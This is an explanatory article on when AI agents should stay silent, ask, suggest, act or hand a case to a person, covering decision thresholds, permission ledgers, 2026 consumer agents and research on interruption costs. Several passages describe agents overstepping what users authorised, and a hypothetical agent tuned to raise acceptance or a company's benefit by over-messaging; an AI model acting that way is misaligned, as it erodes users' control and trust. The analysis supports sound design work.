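# When a conversational AI agent should speak first and when it should defer to a person

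## What it means for an agent to take the initiative or hand over to a person

A conversational AI agent is a program that talks with people in ordinary language and can do things for them, such as search the web, read a calendar or send an email. It runs on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text. For years such programs mostly waited for someone to type a request. Many now write first and keep working while the user is away, and those that serve a company's customers also pass some cases to staff. Their designers must therefore decide when an agent should speak first and when it should leave a matter to a person.

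Suppose a woman has a dentist's appointment at three on Thursday, and a colleague invites her to a budget meeting at the same time. Her assistant can read both her email and her calendar. It could stay silent, since she may notice the clash herself or the colleague may move the meeting. It could ask which of the two she wants to keep. It could suggest a solution, such as a draft reply proposing four o'clock, which she can send or delete. Or it could act by declining the meeting or rebooking the dentist.

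*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such systems, uses the same four options under the names silent, ask, assist and act. A silent agent does nothing the user can see, but it keeps observing and may speak later. An agent can ask for a preference, a missing fact or permission. Assistance is anything the user can reject, such as information or a draft. The agent acts once it uses a tool, commits resources or changes something in the outside world, so a drafted reply counts as assistance until the agent sends it.

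The survey's notation describes every such choice as a triple (*m*, *z*, *ℓ*) of mode, content, and delivery, where delivery covers the channel and any explanation that comes with the message. A proposal to meet at four can reach the user as a phone alert in the middle of a conversation or as a line in tomorrow's morning summary. Only *ℓ* differs between the two, but it may well decide whether the user welcomes the message. A decision opportunity is a moment when the agent could intervene and must choose whether to. At most of these moments the agent has nothing worth saying, so silence is the baseline for judging the other three options. A designer can compare all four by estimating the expected value of each.

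### What the instruction left open

Tang and colleagues argue that an agent can speak first without being proactive. Their example is a timer that the user sets in the morning and that goes off in the afternoon. The timer speaks first, but the user had already chosen both the time and the message.

Their own definition starts from the instruction, meaning the user's current request or any automatic rule already in place, and turns on what the agent added to it. An intervention is proactive if it meets four conditions:

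1. The agent introduced something that the instruction did not entail: an occasion for help, the moment of speaking, a subgoal, a search for information, or a commitment to some outside action.
2. The agent had a real alternative, such as saying nothing or simply finishing the task.
3. The agent chose on the basis of its beliefs about the user's aim, the situation and the consequences.
4. The agent's objective includes a benefit that the user endorses or that serves a shared task.

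An agent that chooses how to word an answer or carry out a search is not taking the initiative if the user has already asked for the content. An agent can take the initiative without long-term memory, constant monitoring or elaborate planning, although these can help it judge what the user needs.

In the dentist example, "You have the dentist at three" might appear on the woman's phone at two o'clock because she set a reminder, or because the agent saw heavy traffic on her route and judged that she would want to leave early. She could not tell the two messages apart, but only the second involved a choice by the agent. If the message came at a bad time, the reminder would need a different setting, while the traffic warning would mean that the agent had misjudged her needs.

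An agent can also be proactive in a conversation that the user began. If the user types "move my dentist's appointment to next week", the agent can pick a free slot or ask which day suits them. Tang and colleagues count the question as proactive if the answer changes what the agent does next and no fixed procedure requires the agent to ask. By this definition, a confirmation screen that appears after every request is not proactive.

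Two kinds of message fit the definition poorly. If a developer writes a rule that sends an alert for every overlap in every calendar, the user gets messages she never requested, but the program makes no judgement when it sends them because the developer made the choice once for everybody. An advertisement that serves only the seller fails the fourth condition, although it takes as much of her attention as a useful warning would. Anyone measuring the total burden of unrequested messages on recipients should count both. For that purpose, the first condition matters most, and proactive behaviour can be defined more broadly as introducing a message, question or action that the user's instructions did not call for.

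### Speaking first, acting alone and answering for the result

People often fail to distinguish who speaks first, how much the agent may do alone, and who is responsible for the result. The first two vary independently, as the Thursday clash shows.

| Case | Who speaks first | Who chose to raise the matter | What the agent does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder that the user set goes off | Agent | User | Shows a fixed message |
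| The agent points out the clash unasked | Agent | Agent | Sends a message and changes nothing |
| The user tells the agent to rebook the dentist | User | User | Changes an outside booking |
| The agent rebooks the dentist unasked | Agent | Agent | Changes an outside booking |

An agent that only gives advice can take a lot of initiative, while an agent that carries out a long, risky task alone may take none if the user specified the task. Vendors sometimes use "autonomous" to mean both taking initiative and working alone. A designer who wants fewer surprises has to know which one is causing them, because a spending limit won't stop unwanted messages.

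How much the agent may do alone depends on permission. In Tang and colleagues' model, the agent may guess at a user's goals, mood and workload, but not at what she has authorised. A separate record, called a permission ledger, lists the authorised actions, the objects and purposes they cover, and when each authorisation expires. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal alters the ledger. If the user has accepted five rescheduled meetings in a row, the agent has good evidence that she would accept a sixth, but it still needs her permission to move it.

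A company can be responsible for what its agent says regardless of who took the initiative or what the agent was permitted to do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The airline was responsible for what it put on its website, even though the customer had started the conversation and the chatbot had only answered him.

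### Leaving the decision to a person

A system has a human in the loop when it must wait for a person to decide or approve something before it goes on. Usually the agent shows an approval prompt, which is a request for permission to take one specific action. Coding agents, which edit and run software, have whole systems for deciding when to show one. A person who watches a log of the agent's work and can press a stop button has some control, but she is not in the loop in this sense because the agent carries on unless she presses it.

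Deferral is the agent's decision to leave a case to a person. Handoff is the transfer of a conversation, with its context, to a human representative, such as a customer service worker, who takes over the case. The two often happen together. For example, a customer asks for a free repair because her washing machine broke down a week after the warranty ended. The agent defers when it judges that the case needs discretion it lacks, and then hands off by passing the conversation to a human representative, along with the purchase date and the steps the customer has already tried.

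Handoff and deferral can also occur separately. If a customer types "let me talk to someone" and the agent transfers her, the customer, not the agent, decided on the handoff. If an agent asked about a mole on the user's arm declines to judge it and advises her to see a doctor, it has deferred without handing anything over. Deferral also differs from silence, because an agent that defers should make sure somebody knows that the case is now theirs, while an agent that says nothing about a calendar clash leaves the user unaware that there is anything to decide.

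### From the Office Assistant to language-model agents

Researchers in the 1990s studied these questions under the name of mixed-initiative interfaces, in which the person and the program can each take the lead. At Microsoft, Eric Horvitz and colleagues built Lumiere, a prototype that estimated from a user's actions whether she needed help and with what. Horvitz's later system LookOut read incoming email and decided whether to offer help with scheduling, which is close to the dentist's case. The best-remembered product is the Office Assistant, an animated paperclip known as Clippy, which Microsoft shipped with Office 97. It used simpler rules than Lumiere to decide when to appear. When a user typed "Dear" at the top of a page, Clippy might offer help with writing a letter, however many letters she had written before. By the strict definition, Clippy was closer to preset automation than to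 a proactive agent, because it took little account of whether the user wanted help at that moment. Many users disliked it. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

The voice assistants of the 2010s, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, mostly waited for a command, and so did the first chatbots built on language models. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced, "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." Pulse did research unprompted and delivered personal updates, drawing on the user's past chats, feedback and connected apps such as a calendar. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) mentioned Clippy and noted that some users already found ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats intrusive. Agents that also act on the user's behalf reached a mass audience in 2026. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026), an investor's commentary, gives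 some of the credit to a start-up called Instinct, whose agent messaged people from the outset to tell them what it could do. Siegler argues that people who can ask for anything often ask for nothing, so an agent that waits for requests gets little use. The argument rests on personal experience with the products, but it explains why companies returned to offering unprompted help after Clippy was ridiculed for it.

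### The consumer agents of December 2026

OpenAI calls its agents dots. Each has its own computer in the cloud and works through the apps that the user connects. The company launched them on 29 September 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. In one of the company's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and looks up the shop's price-match policy, both without being prompted. It then starts a refund request "once you approve".

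That order of events fits a general limit reported by Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*: when a dot does background research on its own initiative, it uses read-only tools, which let it look things up but change nothing. Users can also require approval for particular actions, or block them, through a setting called Custom Rules. Changing a password is always left to the user. OpenAI set that limit in advance for every dot, so the agent is not deferring when it follows it. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, adds that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet, a payment feature for users in the United States, need the user's approval, and that an activity view lets people monitor, stop or redirect a dot's work. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. Users set much of the boundary themselves.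 According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, they choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, at first for adults in the United States, who can message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Once a person has shared a goal, Muse helps to draw up a plan and then "advances the work on its own", as Meta puts it (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). It can fill out forms and negotiate for the user. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, reports that Muse works out its own plan and carries it out once the user has authorised it. A second agent, Sentinel, helps to make sure that Muse does nothing online that the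 user has not approved. The two accounts are consistent if the user authorises a plan and Muse then takes the steps within it alone. This would interrupt the user less often than asking for approval at every step, but she would have to foresee more when approving the plan.

Anthropic's product, Claude Duet, is newer and reaches fewer people. *Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 21 October, opened a waitlist for a research preview to US subscribers of Anthropic's Pro and Max plans. Duet works across connected apps even when the user's devices are off, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). The clearest account of when Duet acts unprompted and when it asks first is Owen's *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (2026), an explainer based on a report in The Verge. Duet watches the connected apps and sends a short brief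 each morning without being asked each time. Before a big step, such as a payment or a deletion, it messages the user for approval.

Google's agent is Gemini Spark. Siegler, writing about Google's position in general, thinks the company has an advantage because it probably already has people's email and calendars, which users of the other agents must first decide to connect.

An approval setting limits what an agent does but has little effect on how often it speaks. According to Owen, Anthropic warns that Duet can misjudge what is urgent, and requiring approval for payments will not stop a needless alert. Early impressions of the messages are favourable. Ortiz, a self-described sceptic about agents, was amazed by the notifications a dot began sending after minimal set-up, and Siegler thinks that both Muse and dots strike the balance well. However, both are technology enthusiasts in their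 first weeks with a new product, and Siegler also expects people to switch off an agent that annoys them by speaking up too often.

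## Choosing between silence, a question, a suggestion and an action

An agent that notices the clash between the dentist appointment and the budget meeting does not know whether the woman wants help with it. Decision theory offers a standard way to choose what to do. The designer estimates the value of each option if she wants help and if she doesn't, weights the two values by their probabilities, and has the agent take the option with the highest weighted average. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this method to software assistants, and much of the recent work on language-model agents builds on it.

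### Expected utility and its thresholds

Horvitz starts with one automated action and one goal that the user may or may not have, such as scheduling a meeting. There are four possible outcomes, because the agent either acts or doesn't and the user either has the goal or doesn't. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that she has the goal, given everything the agent has observed, then

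value of acting = *p* × *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no goal)

The value of doing nothing has the same form with the other two utilities. Plotted against *p*, the two values are straight lines, and they cross at a threshold *p*\*. Setting them equal and solving gives

*p*\* = harm ÷ (harm + gain)

An agent deciding whether to act can compare the harm of an unwanted action with the gain from a wanted one, both measured against doing nothing. If the harm and the gain are equal, the agent should act when *p*, the probability that the person wants the action, is above 0.5. If the harm is nine times the gain, it should act only when *p* is above 0.9. The same calculation can help an agent choose between answering a case and passing it to a human representative.

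Besides staying silent or acting, an agent can ask. Horvitz points out that asking someone who doesn't want help usually does less harm than acting, but asking someone who does want it is usually less useful than simply helping. Asking therefore tends to be the best choice when the probability that the person wants help falls between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the agent should stay silent, and above the higher one, it should act.

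We can illustrate this with invented numbers for the calendar clash. Let *p* be the probability that the woman wants the agent to move the budget meeting, and score each option relative to silence, which is 0. An unwanted question scores −1 because it takes her attention. If she does want the help, moving the meeting scores 8, but asking first scores only 4, because the question loses 1 point and the effort and delay of answering lose another 3.

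| Option | She doesn't want help | She wants help | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | −1 | 4 | −1 + 5*p* |
| Act | −10 | 8 | −10 + 18*p* |

Silence is the best choice when *p* is below 0.20, asking is best from there to 0.69, and acting is best above 0.69. At *p* = 0.5, for example, asking is worth 1.5 and acting is worth −1.

Now suppose she is busy, so that asking is worth one point less whatever she wants. Its value falls to −2 + 5*p*, and the thresholds become 0.40 and 0.62. The agent stays silent more often, as one would hope, but it also acts without asking in some cases where it used to ask, because only the value of asking fell. An unexpected change to her calendar would probably disturb a busy person too, and if acting is also worth one point less, the upper threshold returns to 0.69. A designer who deducts points for interruptions but not for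 unexpected changes will build an agent that acts without asking more often when people are busy.

In this example, the harm from a mistaken action matters more than the burden of asking a question. If an unwanted action loses 50 points instead of 10, perhaps because eight other people have to rearrange their day, acting is the best choice only when the probability that the user wants it is above 0.92. Horvitz gives other examples of what shifts this threshold. It rises when a user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm. It falls on a larger screen, where a needless window hides less, and when a user is rushed, because she loses more if the agent fails to help.

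A suggestion is a fourth line. Say that a draft reply to the colleague is worth −2 if she doesn't want it and 6 if she does, or −2 + 8*p*. With the original values for the other options, asking is now best from 0.20 to 0.33, suggesting from 0.33 to 0.80, and acting above that. Tang and colleagues give the general formula. If option *i* is worth *uᵢ* + *p* × *dᵢ*, the agent can switch between options *i* and *j* only at

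*pᵢⱼ* = (*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*) ÷ (*dⱼ* − *dᵢ*)

and only if no third option is better at that point. An option can therefore drop out entirely. A clumsier draft worth −3 + 7*p* would never be the best choice, because asking beats it at every probability below 1 and acting beats it at 1.

### LookOut

Horvitz tried out these ideas in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want her calendar or a new appointment. It used a support vector machine, a method for sorting items into classes, which the developers had initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. When it was intermediate, LookOut asked whether she wanted help, and when it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to check and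 save.

In the terms of the previous section, that last step is closer to a suggestion than to an action, since the user could easily fix a mistake by correcting the appointment or closing the window. LookOut also made mistakes less disruptive by offering less when it had less information. If it could not work out a day and time from the message, it showed the most relevant week or month instead of guessing. If the user ignored a question, the program apologised and disappeared after a wait that depended on its estimate of how likely she was to want the help.

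Users could set the two thresholds directly or enter their own utilities, from which LookOut calculated the thresholds. The program also kept learning from use. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it stored that message as a new example of one relevant to scheduling. Horvitz found from the habits of several users that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, up to a point where the delay levelled off, and LookOut timed its offers accordingly. The paper shows that the rule could run inside ordinary office software, but it does not compare people working with and without LookOut, so it does not show that the thresholds made anyone better off.

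### The value of waiting

The thresholds above treat silence as if the agent would never get another chance. Usually it will. Suppose that some help is worth 4 points to a user who is on a call, and that interrupting her costs 3. Speaking now yields 4 − 3 = 1, which is better than nothing, so the simple rule tells the agent to speak. But suppose there is also a 0.7 chance that she will be free while the help is still useful, when an interruption would cost only 1, and a 0.3 chance that the help will be useless by then. Waiting is worth

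0.7 × (4 − 1) + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1

The agent should wait, even though speaking now would do her some good. Speaking now would be better only if the chance of a free moment were below one in three, or if not hearing in time would do her real harm. If she would lose 5 points by not hearing in time, waiting would be worth 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6, less than speaking now, and the agent should interrupt the call. *Towards System-Initiative Conversational Information Seeking* (Wadhwa and Zamani, 2021) similarly distinguishes messages that must go out at once, such as a safety warning, from those that can wait for a good moment, such as news matched to the user's tastes.

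Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper first presented in 1999, worked out the calculation for email. Their starting point is that people check their messages anyway, so an alert only brings forward the moment when the user learns something. Its net value is

(loss if she finds the message herself) − (loss if she hears now) − (cost of interrupting her)

A message loses value the longer the user takes to see it, and urgent messages lose value faster. The system estimates how disruptive an interruption would be by averaging over what she might be doing, which it infers from her calendar, the sounds in her office and her use of the keyboard and mouse. For example, suppose a message loses a tenth of a point per minute and the disruption from an alert counts as 2 points. If she would otherwise look in 30 minutes, an immediate alert saves 3 points, so the agent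 should interrupt her. If she would look in 10 minutes, the alert saves only 1 point, so the agent should not interrupt.

The formula also gives a reason to group messages. If a message is worth 1 point and an interruption subtracts 1.5, the message is not worth sending alone. A single alert about three such messages is worth 3 points, so it is worth sending even if the interruption subtracts 2. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding the values this way can overstate the benefit, because messages that arrive together often concern the same thing.

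Calculating the value of waiting is easier than getting an agent to wait. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 23 combinations of language model and agent software in simulated scenarios lasting several days. The agents had particular trouble putting off work that competed with the user's own.

### The value of asking

A question is useful to the extent that its answer might lead the agent to do something better. The value of information, an idea from decision theory, measures this. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. If *V* is the value of the agent's best choice given what it believes, then

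value of a question = (average *V* after the answer) − (*V* now)

where the average covers all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The agent should ask only if this exceeds what the question costs the user.

A question can be worthless by this measure even if the agent learns something from the answer. If *p* in the table is 0.8, moving the meeting is worth 4.4. The agent could ask whether the budget meeting is a regular one. If the two answers are equally likely and would move *p* to 0.7 or 0.9, acting would then be worth 2.6 or 6.2, and the agent would act either way. The average is still 4.4, so the question would only take up her time.

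Asking "Shall I move the meeting?" tells the agent whether she wants the help. If the probability that she does is 0.8, the agent goes on to an action worth 8 points with that probability and otherwise stays silent, for an average of 6.4. That is 2 points more than it would average by acting without asking. However, the question subtracts 1 point and, if she does want the help, another 3 for effort and delay, which comes to 3.4 on average. The agent does better to act without asking. At *p* = 0.5, the same information adds 4 points and asking subtracts 2.5, so the agent should ask. Above the upper threshold in the table, asking loses more points than the information adds.

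Dong and colleagues get the probabilities from the language model itself. The model outputs a probability for each possible goal, predicts how the user would answer a candidate question, and revises the probabilities for each answer. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops when no question is worth asking. They tested the method with two models on guessing among 100 animals, diagnosing 15 diseases, recommending flights and shopping online. They made a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess to see whether the agent would ask more questions when more was at stake. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method matched or beat the best of several simpler rules, including a confidence threshold tuned by hand for each task.

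The method did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In one series of tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked anything scored 0. Its performance also depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are, and they were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

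### What the full model adds

Tang and colleagues combine these ideas in one model. The agent's guesses about the user form a belief *b*, a set of probabilities that it updates after each new observation or reaction. The value of a single step is

task benefit + *β* × long-term benefit − *λ*₁ × interruption − *λ*₂ × questioning − *λ*₃ × faulty execution − *λ*₄ × loss of privacy

The weights *β* and *λ* put these different things on a common scale. Long-term benefit counts only if the user herself endorses it.

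Each step also changes what can happen later. Tang and colleagues write *Q*(*b*, *κ*, *a*) for the value of taking option *a* now and choosing as well as possible afterwards, where *κ* is the permission ledger described in the previous section. Later benefits and costs count for somewhat less than immediate ones. The agent then compares its best alternative with silence:

*Δ* = max *Q*(*b*, *κ*, *a*) − *Q*(*b*, *κ*, silent)

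The agent intervenes only if *Δ* is above zero. Because *Q* accounts for later outcomes, the value of silence includes the chance to speak later, and the value of a question includes the better decisions that its answer allows. The model also permits budgets, such as a limit on the total interruption cost over time. Tang and colleagues offer the model as a way to analyse agents and do not assume that existing systems solve its equations.

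### Permission as a limit

The maximum in that formula covers only admissible options. An option is admissible if the ledger permits it and the probability that it causes a loss above some severe level *H* is no greater than a small number *ε*. The agent checks both conditions before it compares benefits.

A designer could instead treat the lack of permission as a penalty, for example by subtracting 20 points from any unauthorised action. The agent would then go ahead whenever it expected to gain more than 20. A larger penalty only raises that threshold, and the agent itself still estimates whether the benefit exceeds it. An agent that badly misreads a situation may be very confident that its action is valuable, and that is when the user most needs the permission requirement to hold. Requiring permission also protects something that a forecast of benefits leaves out, the woman's right to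 decide who moves her appointments even when the agent would have chosen well.

In the worked example, suppose that *p* is 0.95 but the agent has no permission to write to colleagues. It cannot send the message, which would be worth 7.1, so it compares the draft at 5.6 with the question at 3.75 and offers the draft. It may also ask for permission, so questions have a use besides resolving uncertainty about what she wants.

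The test for severe losses is similar. A booking with a 98% chance of saving the user $100 and a 2% chance of losing her $2,000 gains her $58 on average. If the designer has set *H* at $1,000 and *ε* at 1%, the agent may not make this booking on its own, whatever the average gain, because the possible loss exceeds *H* and its probability exceeds *ε*.

### Why the probability of need is not enough

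Many systems use a simpler rule. They estimate the probability that the user needs help and speak when it passes a fixed level. One weakness is that the right level can change. In the worked example, it rose from 0.20 to 0.40 when the user became busy. Tang and colleagues add that two situations with the same probability of need can call for different decisions, because in one the agent has only a poor suggestion or a risky action to offer.

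Intervening can make an AI agent perform worse, even when the system predicts failures well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch other AI agents at work and predict which tasks would fail. Given one failing and one successful case, it rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it put the chance of failure above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. On a set of 100 questions, this cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38.5% at best. A second agent lost about 2 points and a third lost nothing.

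The reason is that an intervention can rescue a task that was going to fail, but it can also derail one that was going to succeed. If *p* is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that it rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it derails, then intervening helps only if

*p* > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

This has the same form as Horvitz's threshold. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the threshold was about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and intervening raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6% in the full test of 202 tasks. The experiments involved a program interrupting other programs, and people may cope with interruptions better or worse. But the result applies to any agent that can tell when someone is in trouble but has little idea how to help.

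Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, separate need from the probability that the user would accept an offer. Their agent speaks only if the probability of acceptance is at least

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of missed help)

If missed help counts as three times as bad as a false alarm, the minimum probability of acceptance for making an offer is 0.27 when the probability that the person needs help is 0.9, and 0.63 when it is 0.2. On recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday activity, 23% of the offers made by a model trained with this method were false alarms, compared with 50% for an earlier model built for proactive help. A panel of language models judged which offers were needed and acceptable, and its judgments matched those of human volunteers 89% of the time.

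In one comparison in the same paper, a fixed threshold of 0.5 did better than the adjustable one because the estimates of need were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often people really needed help. The fixed threshold scored 81 on F1, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed help, and the adjustable one scored 70. A more refined rule relies more on the estimated probabilities, so errors in them affect it more.

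### Whose utilities, and who sets them

This approach depends on utilities that nobody knows. Researchers have measured some of the harm interruptions do, but no experiment can establish that an unwanted rescheduling is worth minus 10 points to this particular woman. But designers can't really avoid assigning utilities, since a threshold set by hand implies them too, as Horvitz notes. A developer who lets an agent act only at 90% confidence or above has implicitly decided that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. A rough estimate of the utilities is also good enough unless the probability lies close to a threshold.

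Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, try to derive the harm of too much advice instead of setting it by hand. In their model, unneeded advice makes a user less likely to follow the next piece, and advice that saves her from a mistake makes her more likely to. The agent is rewarded only for her correct decisions, so it learns to save its advice for when she needs it. In a simulation that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, simulated users decided correctly 91% of the time with this agent, 85% with one that always advised, and 77% with no advice. The advantage disappeared when users also made a fair number of mistakes on familiar tasks, because constant advice was then the best policy. The model assumes that the advice is always right and that users lose interest at a set rate, and it includes no data from real users. It still relies on guesses about how users behave,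 but these are easier to check than a guess about how harmful too much advice is.

People also differ in how much they want an agent to do unasked, and the same person's preference changes from task to task. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review every change to the application itself. In their study, 30 people responded to written scenarios. Trust fell sharply after an agent went further than the participant wanted just once, even though the result was correct, and it did not always recover when the agent went back to the preferred behaviour. If this holds in daily use, overstepping does much more harm than the inconvenience of undoing one action, and an average set of utilities will be badly wrong for many users.

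An agent can learn some of these preferences, as LookOut did, but Tang and colleagues point out that it gets feedback when a user rejects a bad suggestion and none when it stays silent while the user needs help. They also warn against maximising acceptance or engagement, since an agent can raise both by picking easy moments or persuasive defaults. For choices that matter, it is safer to let users set the limits themselves, as LookOut's users could do with its thresholds.

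A company could add its own benefit to the same formula. Suppose that a shop earns the equivalent of 2 points each time its agent makes a suggestion, and adds them to the −2 + 8*p* from the worked example. The suggestion is now worth 8*p*, which is more than silence is worth at any probability above zero, so the agent would never keep quiet. The only sign of this in its behaviour would be that it talked too much. Tang and colleagues' model has no term for such a benefit, but users cannot inspect the formula. They can more easily check a limit on the number of messages.

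In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested limits on agents' questions. They ran eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks, with simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question used 1 unit of attention, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was not worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. Without a limit, the agents averaged 49.4 out of 100 points for their work.

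| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The last column matters because agents that asked nothing already earned much of the total. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much a user values her attention, a value Zhang and colleagues treat as unknown. They calculate that a limit is worthwhile for anyone who would give up more than about two points of performance to save one unit of attention. The three models that gained most from each unit of attention did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one, so models that ask better questions should be allowed more of them.

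Softer methods were much less effective. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on people's attention by only 16%, and a version of Dong and colleagues' method did not reduce it at all. In Dong and colleagues' own tests, the agent chose from a prepared set of questions and actions. In open-ended customer service, it must also think of the questions and estimate how valuable the answers would be. For now, the expected-utility rule seems more reliable as a guide for designers than as a calculation that a language model performs during a conversation, and a hard limit is a sensible safeguard against the model's errors.

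However, a limit needs exceptions. Zhang and colleagues did not count questions required by the service's rules, such as checks of a customer's identity. A daily limit on unprompted messages would need a similar exception for urgent news. Otherwise, an agent that had used its last message on a price drop could not tell the user that her flight had been cancelled.

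## What unwanted messages cost the people who receive them

The calendar example used an invented penalty of one point for an unwanted question. Researchers have measured the effects of real interruptions in minutes, mistakes and ratings of stress. They have found that these effects can be large, and that the people interrupted often underestimate them.

### Time, mistakes and stress

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people a series of computer tasks that each took about half a minute, such as adding four numbers or answering questions about a passage. Occasionally a side task of about 20 seconds appeared, in which participants chose a title for a news summary or decided whether to trade a share. Both groups did the same work, but the side tasks appeared in the middle of a main task for half the participants and between two main tasks for the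 other half.

People interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer over the main tasks and made twice as many errors as people interrupted between tasks. They also reported 31% to 106% more annoyance, and their anxiety rose twice as much. Bailey and Konstan attribute the difference to a brief drop in mental workload between tasks. Because the tasks were short, a side task had to wait only a few seconds for a better moment. Both groups were interrupted, so these figures measure the extra harm of a bad moment and exclude any harm from an interruption at a good one.

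Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, compared interrupted and uninterrupted work. Their 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager who had to answer 12 emails in each of three rounds. In two rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or sent an instant message about every two minutes. The supervisor's questions were either about staffing, like the emails, or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

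| | No interruptions | Questions about staffing | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (out of 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (out of 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

In a study by Mark and colleagues, people finished emails faster when someone kept interrupting them, excluding the time spent on the interruptions, and they made no more mistakes. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose and become more stressed as a result. A company that tracked only its employees' output would have missed this stress.

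Relevant questions about staffing raised stress about as much as irrelevant ones about hot dogs. This weakens designers' usual defence of unrequested messages, which is that they concern what the user is doing. People who were more open to new experiences finished interrupted work faster, as did those with a strong need for structure, but the two traits together explained only about 14% of the variation.

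*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports the reverse pattern, in which interruptions made tasks take longer and had no effect on stress. People can only hurry if the task allows it, which may partly explain the difference.

Participants in a laboratory also have nothing else to turn to when they are interrupted. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged 2,267 hours of ordinary work on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks. On average, four email alerts and three instant-message alerts arrived every hour. People switched to their email within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts, and to the messaging program within 15 seconds of 71% of instant-message alerts. They then spent eight to ten minutes on the message and whatever else caught their attention. After a quick switch to email, they took another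 16 minutes on average to properly resume what they had been doing, and after a quick switch to an instant message, another 11. After 27% of alerts, they did not return to the window they had been using within two hours. In interviews, they were largely unaware of how long these interruptions lasted.

An email alert probably wastes less than 11 minutes on average. It has a 41% chance of drawing someone away at once, and each switch takes 26 minutes in all, which averages about 11 minutes per alert, but people did some useful work while they were away. They also took almost as long to resume a task when they turned to their email minutes after the alert, apparently by their own choice. Alerts therefore seem to do harm mainly by prompting people to switch tasks, and people seem to take a long time to return after any switch. They returned sooner when the window they had left was still visible,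 so an agent's message should at least not cover the user's work.

Estimates for programmers are similar. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for programmers interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes for those interrupted while working on a program's architecture or security. Designers of language-model agents still draw on the older experiments. For example, Zhang and colleagues, who tested limits on agents' questions, cite the study by Mark and colleagues.

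### Interruptions from an AI assistant

Unlike an email alert, an AI assistant offers help with the task it interrupts. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether programmers welcome this. They built an assistant on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and asked 18 computer science students to write three small programs, using a different version of the assistant for each program. The reactive version helped only when asked. The two proactive versions also stepped in at other times, for example when the student had pasted in several lines of code, run the program or stopped typing for 30 seconds. One of the proactive versions also had its own cursor and a short status message, so that the student could see what it was doing.

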